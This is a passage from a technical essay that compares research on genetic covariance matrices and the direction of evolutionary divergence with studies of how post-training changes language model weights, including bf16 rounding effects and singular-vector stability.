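Drift alone doesn't fit these trees well. Drift alone should put 84% of the divergence on the leading axis, the same share as in G, while selection in random directions should put at least 96% there. Costa e Silva and colleagues observed 94%, which was statistically significantly different from 84%. The populations also differ more in these traits than in neutral genetic markers, which is a sign of selection. But selection could have shaped G too. If resistance to wood decay requires a particular combination of wood properties, selection within populations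 could concentrate genetic variance along that combination, and differences in disease risk could then move populations along it.

Pupfish of the genus *Cyprinodon* are a much younger case. According to *Hybridization alters the shape of the genotypic fitness landscape*, a generalist species on San Salvador Island in the Bahamas gave rise to a snail-eater and a scale-eater in less than 10,000 years. *Adaptive radiation along ecological and morphological lines of least resistance* (2025) compares variation among generalists with the differences between species in two Caribbean groups of pupfish. It measures diet as well as the usual skull and jaw shape, and reports that the main axes of variation among generalists, in both diet and shape, matched the main axes of species divergence almost everywhere.

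The diet result is surprising because generalists rarely eat the foods that the specialists depend on. So a behaviour can be rare and still lie along one of a population's main axes of variation. But diet depends partly on which foods are available, so variation in diet isn't necessarily genetic.

Interbreeding is another possible explanation. The San Salvador species still exchange genes, and genes from specialists could add variance to the generalists in the direction that separates the species. Schluter considered this for his own data but thought it unlikely to be general, because his song sparrows do not hybridize with the other species, and his two flycatchers hybridize but had not diverged along gmax.

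### Constraint, shared selection or drift

Under the constraint explanation, populations respond fastest to selection along gmax and, where there are several fitness peaks, tend to reach those in that direction. Schluter favoured this explanation but could not rule out that selection had shaped both G and the divergence.

Suppose a lake contains plankton and bottom-dwelling prey. Fish with narrow mouths and many gill rakers do well on plankton, fish with wide mouths and few gill rakers do well on the bottom, and other combinations do badly on both. Selection could then build up genetic variance along the line between the two successful types. If the population later splits into two species, one for each food, they will differ along gmax even though G never prevented them from evolving in another direction.

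Drift also spreads populations along gmax, as the previous section showed. Schluter chose traits that affect feeding and survival to make drift a less likely cause, but his angles alone can't rule it out.

Chenoweth, Rundle and Blows (2010), in *The Contribution of Selection and Genetic Constraints to Phenotypic Divergence*, tried to separate selection from constraint by measuring both. They studied nine populations of the fly *Drosophila serrata* along 1,450 km of the Australian east coast. Females choose males partly by the scent of waxy compounds on the males' bodies. An earlier comparison with neutral genetic markers had ruled out drift as the cause of much of the difference between populations.

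Chenoweth and colleagues used mate-choice tests on 1,809 males to estimate the selection gradient β in each of nine populations for eight traits describing these compounds. They estimated each population's G matrix from separate breeding experiments. If selection alone determined divergence, the populations would diverge along the main axes of B, the covariance matrix of the nine selection gradients. If the populations shared the same G, each response would be Gβ, and the predicted divergence would have covariance GBG. They made a third prediction by multiplying each population's β by its own G.

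They compared the two leading axes of each prediction with the two leading axes of observed divergence. Their overlap score is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two planes, and can be at most 2. Two random planes in eight dimensions would score 0.5 on average. The angles in the last column follow from the published trait weights.

| Prediction | Overlap score (maximum 2) | Angle between the leading axes |
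|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 0.20 | 89° |
| Selection with a shared G | 0.80 | 55° |
| Selection with each population's own G | 1.07 | 61° |
| Chance | 0.50 | 73° |

Selection alone predicted the direction of divergence no better than chance, but including G improved the prediction considerably. In most populations selection was nearly perpendicular to gmax, yet on average 59% of the predicted response lay along gmax because the genetic variance there was large.

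The improvement is less conclusive than it looks from the scores alone. The 95% confidence interval for the third score, 0.32 to 0.94, excludes the selection-only score of 0.20, but it includes the chance level and does not contain the estimate itself, 1.07. The leading axis accounts for 99.8% of the observed divergence, and both predictions that include G are more than 50° away from it.

Chenoweth and colleagues measured only sexual selection, but these compounds also help flies retain water, so climate probably affects them too. They also cite evidence that persistent sexual selection has used up genetic variance in the directions females prefer. If so, selection has partly shaped G, and the fact that including G improves the prediction does not show that constraint acted independently of selection.

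Their design would be easier to apply to language models, because researchers can calculate the loss gradient, the counterpart of β, exactly at every step. They could then test whether predictions based on both the training objective and the tangent kernel are better than predictions based on the objective alone.

### Fly wings change too slowly

Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) found the strongest relationship between variation and divergence, in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*. They measured more than 50,000 wings, including wings from 112 species in the fruit-fly family, and described each wing by its size and 20 shape variables. For each of a set of perpendicular directions in the space of these variables, they estimated the variance that new mutations add per generation, the genetic variance within a population, and the rate at which species diverge.

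Wing shape diverged faster in directions with more mutational variance. On logarithmic scales, the slope was 1.02, and mutational variance explained 92% of the differences in rate. A slope of 1 means that a direction with twice the mutational variance diverges twice as fast. The slope against standing genetic variance was 1.18. These results are evidence that the rate of divergence increases with variance across the whole ranking of directions, which a single angle with gmax can't show.

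The slow pace of wing evolution is hard to reconcile with a simple constraint account, in which a shortage of variation holds wings back and they change about as fast as the supply of variation allows. Houle and colleagues found that wings diverged at less than one ten-thousandth of the rate expected from drift. Mutation produces as much variance in 187 generations as evolution produced between species in a million years, or roughly ten million generations. In the laboratory, artificial selection can shift wing shape by several genetic standard deviations within tens of generations.

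Something must therefore keep wings close to their current shape, most likely stabilizing selection, which removes individuals far from an optimum. But a population with this much variation could follow a slowly moving optimum in any direction. Its divergence should then depend on where the optimum goes, with little or no relationship to G. Houle and colleagues compared the predictions of several models with what they observed:

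| Model | Slope of divergence on mutational variance | Rate of divergence | Resemblance between related species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | High | High |
| Directional selection that fluctuates | 2 | High | High |
| Optimum that wanders slowly without limit | About 0 | Low | High |
| Optimum that fluctuates around a fixed point at an intermediate speed | 0 to 1 | Low | Low |
| Observed in fly wings | About 1 | Low | High |

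None of the models matches all three observations. *The paradox of predictability provides a bridge between micro- and macroevolution* (Tsuboi, Sztepanacz and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of predictability as a striking exception to the usual mismatch between short-term and long-term evolution.

The constraint account could still hold if most mutations affecting the wing also cause harm elsewhere in the body, so that evolution can't use them. Houle and colleagues estimated that requiring all other measured wing traits to stay fixed reduces the usable variation by a factor of about 10, far short of the 10,000 needed. Harmful effects outside the wing could reduce it further. But the harm would also have to remove a similar share of the variation in every direction, or the slope would no longer be close to 1.

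*Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (Rohner and Berger, 2025) tested for such harm in 71 genetic lines of another fly, *Sepsis punctum*. Rohner and Berger found no relationship between wing shape and survival, lifespan, development rate, body size or early reproduction, though they caution that the experiment could have missed small effects. They also extended the comparison to more than 900 species and 185 million years. The slope of divergence against mutational variance was 0.66, and divergence was again about 10,000 times slower than drift would predict.

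Their preferred explanation is that selection has shaped how wings develop. Their earlier study, *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* (2023), compared the left and right wings of individual flies. Both wings have the same genes and grow in the same environment, so differences between them show which shapes development most easily produces by accident. These differences followed the same directions as mutations and species divergence. They matched recent local adaptation less well, although a simple constraint should show most clearly in recent evolution, before populations have had time to overcome it. The direction in which *S. punctum* wings vary with latitude accounted for 14% of the accidental variance, compared with 5% for a random direction.

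### Fossils and moving optima

In *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024) tested the relationship in many kinds of organism, one trait at a time. They measured evolvability as a trait's additive genetic variance divided by the square of its average, which makes traits in different units comparable. Their data included 2,011 population averages, 676 species averages, and 589 fossil series with samples between 10 years and 7.6 million years apart.

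For fossils, they had to estimate genetic variance from phenotypic (visible) variance. Across living species, genetic variance rose almost in proportion to phenotypic variance, which supports both their estimates and Schluter's use of the phenotypic axis.

| Comparison | Increase in divergence for 1% more evolvability | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| Populations | 0.46% | 30% |
| Species | 0.36% | 12% |
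| Fossil series | 0.42% | 37% |

These slopes are much smaller than those for fly wings partly because Holstad and colleagues measured divergence as a distance, whereas Houle and colleagues used variances. Squaring the distances to make them comparable doubles the slopes on a logarithmic scale, to 0.92, 0.72 and 0.84. The larger difference is that variation predicted divergence better in fly wings, where it explained 92% of the differences in shape. Because Holstad and colleagues compared single traits, their results don't show whether evolution follows the combinations of traits described by gmax.

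They reject drift because the total change between fossil samples hardly grew with the time between them. They also reject a simple shortage of variation, because moderate selection on a moderately evolvable trait could produce the median fossil change of 5% in 29 generations, and the median gap between samples was 35,115 years.

Their alternative is that optima fluctuate too quickly for populations to keep up. If V is the variance of the optimum over time, a is the rate at which the optimum returns to its central value, and r is the rate at which the population approaches the optimum, then the variance of the population's average trait is

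D = Vr / (r + a)

The rate r is proportional to evolvability. If r is one-ninth of a, the population shows 10% of the optimum's variance, and doubling its evolvability raises this to 18%. If r is nine times a, doubling evolvability raises it only from 90% to 95%. Evolvability can therefore affect divergence over millions of years, provided that populations always lag behind optima that move within decades.

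The fossil data fit this model with fluctuations lasting from one year to about a century. But the formula for the fit gives the same result if r and a are swapped, so the data can't show whether populations change more slowly than their optima. Holstad and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't explain why differences in fly wings keep accumulating over millions of years.

They disagree with Rohner and Berger's view that selection has shaped genetic variation to match divergence. That view could explain their own slopes only if the strength of stabilizing selection varied at least 10,000-fold between traits, which they consider implausible. Rohner and Berger make their case only for wings, so both groups could be right about their own data.

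### What species comparisons cannot show

Comparisons of living species rarely show what selection favoured in the past. Two stickleback populations may differ along gmax because G biased their evolution towards that axis when their optima lay elsewhere, or because their optima were on it from the start. Fossils show some of the path a population took, but not the selection that caused it.

Most studies also use a G matrix estimated from one or a few living populations to represent thousands or millions of years. If G changed during that time, today's gmax may be a result of the divergence it appears to predict. Comparisons of living species also leave out species that died out because they lacked variation in the direction they needed to evolve, so these comparisons could miss the most severe constraints.

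To separate the explanations, researchers need an experiment in which selection is known and G differs, or in which selection acts directly against gmax. Biologists can do this only with organisms that breed quickly. Language model researchers can start from the same base model repeatedly, change the training objective, and record every step.

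## Does the genetic covariance matrix stay constant, and can selection push against it?

Lande's equation predicts one generation of change. Over many generations, each one has its own G matrix and selection gradient, and the total change is the sum of the separate responses:

total change = G₁β₁ + G₂β₂ + … + Gₜβₜ

If G stays the same, the total evolutionary change is G times the sum of the selection gradients. Biologists can then use a single G matrix to predict long-term change from selection, or to work backwards from the divergence of two species to the selection that caused it. If G changes, a matrix measured in a living population describes only the most recent generation's response to selection.

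### Size, shape and orientation

The size of G is its total genetic variance, its shape is how unequally that variance is spread over the eigenvectors, and its orientation is the directions of those eigenvectors. In the earlier two-trait example, the variance is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). Suppose selection favours higher values of trait 1 and ignores trait 2.

| Change to G | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) | Response to selection on trait 1 |
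|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.2 | (1, 0.8) |
| Half the size | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.4) |
| Rounder shape | 1.2 | 0.8 | (1, 0.2) |
| Axes swapped | 0.2 | 1.8 | (1, −0.8) |

Halving the size of G slows evolution but doesn't change its direction. Making G rounder weakens the bias, so the response is 34° from (1, 1) instead of 6°. Swapping its axes makes trait 2 fall instead of rise. The idea that species diverge along gmax therefore requires G to keep its orientation and stay elongated, though its size can vary.

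### Three ways to compare G matrices

The random skewers method applies the same random selection gradients to two matrices and compares the responses. Melo, Garcia and colleagues (2016), in *EvolQG*, a software package for such comparisons, define the score as the average cosine between the two responses:

RS(A, B) = average over β of cos(Aβ, Bβ)

A score of 1 means that the two populations would always respond in the same direction. Two matrices can score well above zero and still differ greatly. The original matrix in the table and the one with swapped axes score about 0.41, even though their leading eigenvectors are perpendicular. A population with some variance in every direction always responds within 90° of the selection gradient, so two responses to the same gradient usually point partly in the same direction. Melo and colleagues test significance against the cosines of random vectors,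 which average zero, but they warn that a significant score may still be too low for a given purpose.

Krzanowski's common subspace analysis looks for directions that contain much of the variance in every population. For each of p populations, take the k leading eigenvectors of G, with k at most half the number of traits, and make them the columns of a matrix Aᵢ. Then compute

H = A₁A₁ᵀ + A₂A₂ᵀ + … + AₚAₚᵀ

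The eigenvectors of H are the shared directions, and each eigenvalue lies between 0 and p. A direction with eigenvalue p lies entirely within the leading subspace of every population. The method doesn't account for how much variance each direction has within that subspace, so it can't detect that one population's first eigenvector is another's second. Calculating the variance hᵀGh along each shared direction h in each population can reveal such differences.

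The eigentensor method finds the main ways in which G matrices differ. It treats each matrix as a point whose coordinates are its variances and covariances (8 variances and 28 covariances for eight traits), then runs a principal component analysis on these points. Each component, called an eigentensor, can be written as a matrix, and the eigenvectors of that matrix show which trait combinations gained or lost the most genetic variance.

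If populations differ only in the size of G, the first eigentensor is proportional to G and its leading eigenvector is gmax. In the toy example, doubling G adds 1.8 to the variance along gmax and 0.2 along the other axis. So G may have changed most along gmax only because the whole matrix grew or shrank.

### How sampling error creates differences

Any finite sample varies most along some direction, even if the population varies equally in all directions. A second sample from the same population may vary most along a different direction, and the two samples will then seem to come from populations with different leading eigenvectors.

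Berner (2012), in *How much can the orientation of G's eigenvectors tell us*, simulated the genetic covariance matrix G for four traits with known genes. G's leading eigenvector was unstable when the traits were genetically independent and had similar variances. It was more stable when one trait varied much more than the others, when the traits shared more genes, or when the sample was larger. The median sample in 18 published studies of genetic constraint was 50 individuals or families. In the simulations, samples of that size were often too small to determine the eigenvector's direction.

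Resampling the data doesn't always reveal the problem. If a small sample happens to be elongated in one direction, most resamples of it will be too. Berner found cases where the leading eigenvector was fairly stable across resamples but completely unstable across independent samples.

Melo and colleagues correct similarity scores for this error. They estimate each matrix's repeatability, the score expected between repeated samples from the same population. They then divide the observed score by the geometric mean of the two repeatabilities. With repeatabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, an observed score of 0.72 becomes 0.85.

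Even a precisely measured eigenvector may not correspond to a shared genetic cause. In one of Berner's models, traits 1 and 3 each share genes with trait 2 but none with each other. All three still have large positive weights on the leading eigenvector, so a biologist might wrongly conclude that one set of genes affects all of them.

### How often G matrices agree

*Understanding the Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix* (Arnold, Bürger and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 31 studies that tested whether pairs of G matrices share eigenvectors. The matrices shared at least one eigenvector in 74% of 97 comparisons between populations of the same species and in 78% of 32 comparisons between species. These figures can make the matrices look more alike than they are, because they include pairs that share only one eigenvector and because tests on small samples can miss real differences.

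G can also change quickly. *Rapid evolutionary responses of life history traits to different experimentally-induced pollutions* reports very rapid changes in the G matrices of nematode worms moved to polluted environments. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* reports that mutation and drift alone, without selection, change the orientation of G unpredictably within tens to hundreds of generations.

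### Anolis lizards

*Anolis* lizards in the West Indies have evolved similar body types independently on different islands. Trunk-ground species have long limbs, trunk-crown species have short ones, and grass-bush species have narrow bodies and long hindlimbs. McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues estimated the genetic covariance matrix (G) for seven species from lineages that separated 20 to 40 million years ago in *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance* (2018). They bred the lizards in the laboratory, took 9,369 X-ray images of 2,904 young, and measured eight bones or body widths, correcting for body length.

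The G matrices differed most in size and least in shape. The coefficient of variation was 27% for size (total genetic variance), 21% for orientation (the angle between gmax and the main axis of species divergence), and 7.5% for shape (the share of variance along gmax). The gmax vectors of any two species were between 12° and 47° apart. Only 5% of random pairs would be closer than 47.6°, so every pair was more similar than chance predicts, but some were not very similar.

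The common subspace analysis used the four leading eigenvectors of each matrix. Two directions were almost fully shared, with eigenvalues of 6.94 and 6.56 out of a maximum of 7. The eigenvalues of all eight directions must average 3.5, though the leading ones would exceed that even by chance. The first shared direction mainly describes limb length and contains 46–61% of each species' genetic variance. The second mainly describes body and head width and contains 13–30%.

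Divergence followed the same order:

| Main axis of divergence | Share of divergence | Angle to first shared direction | Angle to second shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.5% | 21° | 90° |
| Second | 18.5% | 89° | 41° |

The 21° angle is less striking because all the weights in both vectors are positive, as with body size in the finches, and two such vectors in eight dimensions would be about 40° apart by chance. However, McGlothlin and colleagues also used an estimate of the ancestral G matrix to compare genetic variance with divergence across eight perpendicular directions. On logarithmic scales the slope was 1.40, and genetic variance explained 88% of the differences in divergence. As in the fly wings, the relationship holds across the whole ranking of directions.

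In the eigentensor analysis, G had changed most in limb length, in a direction 30° from the first shared direction and 32° from the main axis of divergence. Most of this change appears to be in the overall size of G. The species' positions on the first eigentensor had a correlation of 0.95 with their total genetic variance. When divergence in genetic variance was regressed on genetic variance across directions, the slope was 1.83. Rescaling G would give a slope of 2 if that divergence is a variance between species. The two species from a small Bahamian island had smaller G matrices than those from Puerto Rico and Jamaica, as expected from drift in small populations.

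The overlap between genetic variance and divergence lasted much longer than expected from a temporary bias on the way to a fixed optimum. Anoles had millions of years to adapt, and biologists have strong evidence that their limbs did adapt to their habitats. Genetic constraint could have steered the lizards towards fitness peaks that differed in limb length, or selection could have shaped both G and the divergence. McGlothlin and colleagues consider selection more plausible but can't rule out constraint.

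A third possibility is that the way limbs develop has hardly changed. *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution* argues that stable development would channel both standing variation and long-term divergence in the same directions. It is still unclear why development would remain stable for so long.

### A wildflower whose genetic variance changed with it

*Evolution of Genetic Variance during Adaptive Radiation* (Walter, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) examines four ecotypes (populations adapted to different habitats) of an Australian wildflower, *Senecio pinnatifolius*. The ecotypes are less than a million years old and differ in plant architecture and leaves. They also differ in how much genetic variance they have and in which combinations of traits show it. Much of the divergence in average traits was in combinations whose genetic variance had also changed.

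Natural selection can produce this pattern by making rare alleles (gene variants) more common. An allele with frequency p and effect a contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the additive variance. If selection raises its frequency from 1% to 50%, its contribution grows about 25-fold. Genetic variance therefore increases in the direction of selection, which speeds up further change in that direction.

A biologist who explains the divergence using a G matrix measured afterwards could therefore mistake a result for a cause. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to explain how post-training changed it using the main axes of the post-trained model.

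### What keeps the orientation stable

No general equation describes how G changes under selection, mutation and drift in a finite population, so biologists rely on simulations. *Stability of the G-Matrix in a Population Experiencing Pleiotropic Mutation, Stabilizing Selection* (Jones, Arnold and Bürger, 2003) concluded that G should be extremely stable for some sets of traits and unstable for others.

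Arnold and colleagues show five simulations of this kind, each with two traits, 2,000 generations and an effective population size of 342. The mutational correlation measures how strongly new mutations tend to affect both traits in the same direction. The selectional correlation measures how strongly selection favours individuals in which the two traits match.

| Mutational correlation | Selectional correlation | Average genetic correlation |
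|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

The orientation of G fluctuated wildly in the first simulation but hardly moved in the last. In intermediate cases, G was a compromise between the pattern of mutation and the pattern of selection. G is also more stable in large populations, because drift disturbs it less.

Directional selection can either stabilize or destabilize G. Jones, Arnold and Burger (2004), in *Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix on a Landscape*, simulated a moving optimum and found that directional selection can make G more stable. Arnold and colleagues explain that this happens when the optimum moves along the selective line of least resistance, the direction in which fitness falls off most slowly. Movement perpendicular to the genetic line of least resistance makes G less stable. Migration from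 a population with a different optimum has similar effects. It can lengthen G along the line between the two optima, or fatten and rotate G if that line runs across the selective line of least resistance.

In later simulations where mutation patterns could also evolve, the mutational correlation slowly came to match selection, which made G even more stable. These models leave out interactions between genes, and most include only two traits, so they may not describe real organisms well.

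Lasting selection is one of the main things that keep gmax stable, so a stable gmax is weak evidence for constraint. Arnold and colleagues called for direct comparisons of G with the pattern of selection, which were still rare when they wrote.

### Nematodes in salt

In an evolution experiment, biologists can measure G before selection begins. Mallard, Afonso and Teotónio (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, did this with the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Their ancestral population had lived at low salt in the laboratory for 140 generations. They gradually raised the salt concentration over 35 generations in three replicate populations, then kept it high for 15 more. The seven traits they measured were body size and the rates at which worms switched between staying still, moving forward and moving backward.

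In high salt, the ancestral gmax accounted for about 75% of the genetic variance. After 50 generations the populations had become fitter in the new environment, and their main axis of divergence was about 15° from gmax, calculated from the published trait weights. Two random axes in seven dimensions are about 71° apart on average.

The result looks much weaker against a stricter baseline. Genetic variance along the axis of divergence was 93% of the variance along gmax, but it was still 80–91% when Mallard and colleagues shuffled the data to remove real genetic differences. Shuffling preserves the relative variances of the traits, and these alone produce most of the overlap.

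Mallard and colleagues also estimated the direction of selection in the ancestral population, using the genetic covariance between each trait and fertility in high salt. Their best estimates put the selection gradient about 74° from gmax, far from the direction in which the populations evolved. Lande's equation predicts such a difference when G is very elongated. But the gradient is too uncertain to confirm the difference, because none of its seven entries was reliably different from zero once they allowed for error in both G and the covariances with fertility.

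Mallard and colleagues predicted the overall direction of evolution better than they predicted changes in individual traits. The direction they predicted from the ancestral population was close to the observed one in all three replicates, but only when they measured the traits in high salt. They could confidently predict the evolution of only one trait, and they could not predict how far any trait would change.

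Adaptation also removed about half of the populations' genetic variance in 50 generations, whereas drift should have removed less than 5%. The loss was greatest in a direction about 11° from gmax, so evolution along the line of least resistance made that line less dominant.

A companion experiment shows that G can change while average traits stay the same. In *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence*, Mallard, Noble and colleagues (2023) kept related populations in a constant environment for 240 generations. The populations' average movement showed no directional change, but over the last 100 generations they lost genetic variance, especially along the ancestral gmax. Halfway through those 100 generations, gmax was still similar to the ancestral gmax in two of three replicates. By the end, the similarity was no greater than chance in any of them.

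They attribute these changes to drift, because the variance was not lost mainly in the directions under stabilizing selection. But the usual formula predicts that drift would remove only about 5% of the variance in 100 generations at their estimated effective population size of 1,000, so the size of the loss is puzzling. Whatever caused the loss, stable averages are not evidence of a stable G. A language model's average behaviour could likewise stay the same while the covariance of its activations changed.

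### Slow directions and closed directions

*Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* notes that adaptation may be slow or impossible when gmax points away from the direction of selection. Adaptation is slow if there is little genetic variance in the direction of selection, and impossible if there is none. The two cases are hard to distinguish statistically, because a variance estimate near zero is usually compatible with both.

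A trait can also vary a lot and still have little freedom to evolve independently. In the toy example, trait 1 has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with trait 2. If selection holds trait 2 fixed, the usable variance of trait 1 falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Biologists call this remaining variance the trait's conditional evolvability. If the correlation were 1, the conditional evolvability would be zero, even though trait 1 would still have a variance of 1.

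Artificial selection directly tests whether populations can evolve in directions with little genetic variance, and Berner recommends it over interpreting eigenvectors. In one experiment that Mallard and colleagues describe, researchers selected flies for combinations of waxy compounds that had little genetic variance. The populations responded within six generations, but the response was inconsistent between replicates and therefore hard to predict.

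Traits with similar correlations can differ greatly in how freely they evolve. The butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has several eyespots on its wings, which tend to resemble each other in both size and colour. In 2002, Beldade, Koops and Brakefield selected for one eyespot to become larger and another smaller, and the eyespots evolved in opposite directions despite the correlation. In 2008, Allen and colleagues compared size with colour and found that size again evolved in every direction they selected. Colour (the balance of black and gold) changed only when they selected both eyespots to change in the same way.

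Size and colour had similar patterns of variation at the start, so no one could have predicted the difference from G. The difference probably arose from how eyespots develop. An eyespot's size depends largely on a signal from its own centre, whereas its colours depend on how the surrounding wing tissue responds to that signal. Eyespots can differ more easily in the strength of their signals than in a response they share.

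Selection can also change G during the test. In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, artificial selection for taller *Brassica rapa* plants greatly reduced the genetic variance in height. The G matrix of unselected control plants still correctly predicted the direction of most responses, but the matrix of the tall plants would have badly underestimated the response in height. A biologist who measured only the tall plants could wrongly conclude that height had little genetic variance before selection.

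A population that doesn't respond to selection in some direction may still be able to evolve that way. A direction with a thousandth of the variance along gmax responds a thousand times more slowly to equally strong selection, so a ten-generation experiment could easily miss the response. Later mutations could also add variance in a direction that has none now. Likewise, if a language model moves when trained directly towards a low-variance direction, then change in that direction is possible, but if it doesn't move, a longer run or different training data might still move it.

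## Weight changes in released and retrained models

Many developers release a model's weights from before and after post-training. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the exact weight update, ΔW. For weights, the preference claim is that ΔW lies mainly along the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrix W.

In many models these leading directions barely move. Any small update would leave them in place, so their stability doesn't show whether fine-tuning works within them or avoids them, though some researchers infer the first and others the second.

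### Small updates hardly rotate anything

Yu and colleagues studied BERT-type language models and vision models, and they attribute the stability of the leading singular vectors mainly to small updates. Lower-ranked vectors and those in deeper layers rotated more. They measured the size of an update by dividing each singular value of the update ΔW by the singular value of the same rank in the weight matrix W. In some matrices, this ratio was about 1 or higher for the leading direction, but the leading vector was still stable. In those matrices, the leading singular vectors of ΔW pointed in nearly the same directions as those of W.

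The toy matrix from the first section, with singular values of 3 and 1, illustrates the problem with using rotation as evidence. An update can strengthen an existing direction, or it can connect the input side of one direction to the output side of another:

| Size of update | What the update does | New singular values | Rotation of the leading input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Strengthens the leading direction | 3.1 and 1 | 0° |
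| 0.1 | Strengthens the weaker direction | 3 and 1.1 | 0° |
| 0.1 | Connects the weaker input to the leading output | 3.0 and 1.0 | 2° |
| 3 | Strengthens the leading direction | 6 and 1 | 0° |
| 3 | Connects the weaker input to the leading output | 4.3 and 0.7 | 47° |

The first two updates cause no rotation, although one lies entirely along the leading direction and the other entirely off it. A lack of rotation is more informative when the update is large, because a large update can leave the leading vectors in place only if it is nearly aligned with them. However, Yu and colleagues checked alignment in matrices whose leading vectors had stayed in place despite a large update, so they were almost certain to find it. The share of all large updates that are aligned would be better evidence.

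They also tested whether fine-tuned models still depend on the pretrained directions. In BERT models fine-tuned on two language-understanding tasks, restoring the pretrained singular vectors barely reduced accuracy, while substituting random vectors reduced it sharply. This supports the view that fine-tuning reuses pretrained directions. It also means that the small rotations contributed little to what the models learned, so the learned changes must lie in slightly changed singular values or outside the leading directions.

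Training on random labels rotated the vectors substantially. Yu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on a fit between pretraining and the new task. But random labels are also harder to learn and probably require larger updates, which would rotate the vectors regardless of that fit.

### Which stored weights change

Zhu and colleagues looked at individual weights in published checkpoints. SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, and RLVR left between 36% and 92% unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity of RLVR's changes comes from rounding.

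Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size. A stored weight of 0.02 changes only if training moves it by more than about 0.00006, while the threshold for a weight of 0.001 is about 0.000004. Rounding therefore hides a change of 0.00001 in the larger weight but not in the smaller one.

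Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues made the changes larger by raising the learning rate. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes a similar problem with supervised training. In a first round of runs that stored the weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most 0.001% stayed the same.

Sparsity might still show which weights training tends to change. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one middle layer this overlap was about 0.58, against 0.43 if each run had changed its weights independently. These figures imply that each run changed about 60% of the layer's weights,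 and that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in another.

Independence is too weak a baseline, because all five runs started from the same weights, and changes show up more easily in small weights. Suppose the weights and their updates follow normal distributions, each update is unrelated to the weight it changes, and rounding hides any change smaller than a fixed fraction of the weight. If each run visibly changes 60% of the weights, two runs will have an overlap of 0.55. This is only a rough estimate, since real weights are not exactly normal, but rounding could account for most of the difference between 0.43 and 0.58.

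The changes also formed stripes, along rows in some attention matrices and along columns in others. These stripes appeared early in training and persisted. Zhu and colleagues saw similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models. The stripes could form because some rows and columns receive larger updates, or because some contain smaller weights.

Altaf gives better evidence that the base model influences where training changes it, because those runs used 32-bit weights. For each pair of updates to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Altaf measured how much the 16 leading output directions of ΔW overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26–0.32 and runs on different kinds of data scored 0.20–0.22, while random directions would score 0.02–0.04. Even updates from training on Wikipedia and on Python code therefore share some directions. Altaf compared the updates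 only with each other, so the scores don't show whether the shared directions are leading directions of W.

### Principal weights

Zhu and colleagues define the "principal weights" of W as the largest entries of a low-rank approximation to W. RLVR changed fewer of these weights than expected by chance, and more of the weights with the smallest magnitudes. When the researchers removed small weights from the principal set, the overlap between that set and the weights RLVR changed fell further.

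Rounding would produce all three results. Principal weights tend to be large, so a change of a given size is less likely to be visible in them, and removing the small ones leaves those in which changes are hardest to see. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result for small weights partly to rounding, but they interpret the result for principal weights as evidence that training avoids changing them. They note that the training software kept its gradient sums and optimizer state in 32-bit precision. This lets small changes accumulate during training, but it doesn't make them visible in a bf16 file. Comparing the sizes of the unrounded updates on principal and other weights would show whether training avoids the principal ones.

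The contrasting claim that SFT targets principal weights is based largely on earlier work on efficient fine-tuning. The paper's own overlap measure could hardly show this, because SFT changed 81–99% of the stored weights, so its overlap with any group of weights must be close to chance.

### The Three-Gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with three "gates": a limit on each step, the geometry of the pretrained model, and numerical precision.

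The first gate limits how far one reinforcement learning step can change the model's output distribution. With an explicit KL penalty of strength β, the ideal step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The paper proves that fitting the model to this target distribution changes its outputs no more than moving all the way to the target would, apart from an error that vanishes for small steps. For training without a penalty, the paper derives a limit by assuming that clipping keeps each token's new probability within a factor of 1 ± ε of the old one. This assumption may not hold exactly, because clipping only switches off gradients.

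A limit on output change also limits weight change. If the step's KL divergence is at most K, and the curvature F (the Fisher matrix) is at least μ in every direction the update uses, then for small steps

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes.

The second gate begins with a standard result from 1972, Wedin's theorem. Let θ be the largest angle between the subspaces of the k leading singular vectors before and after the step. Then

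sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update, and σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are neighbouring singular values of W. For the toy matrix the gap between singular values is 2, so an update of size 0.1 can rotate the leading direction by at most 2.9°. Similar results limit the change in each singular value to ‖ΔW‖₂.

These proofs show that a small step rotates the leading subspaces only a little. This is true wherever the update lies, and it is equally true of a small SFT step or a small random one. The proofs also cover only one step at a time, whereas one of the models Zhu and colleagues analyse had more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues also found that, in a run without a KL penalty, the divergence from the base model kept rising.

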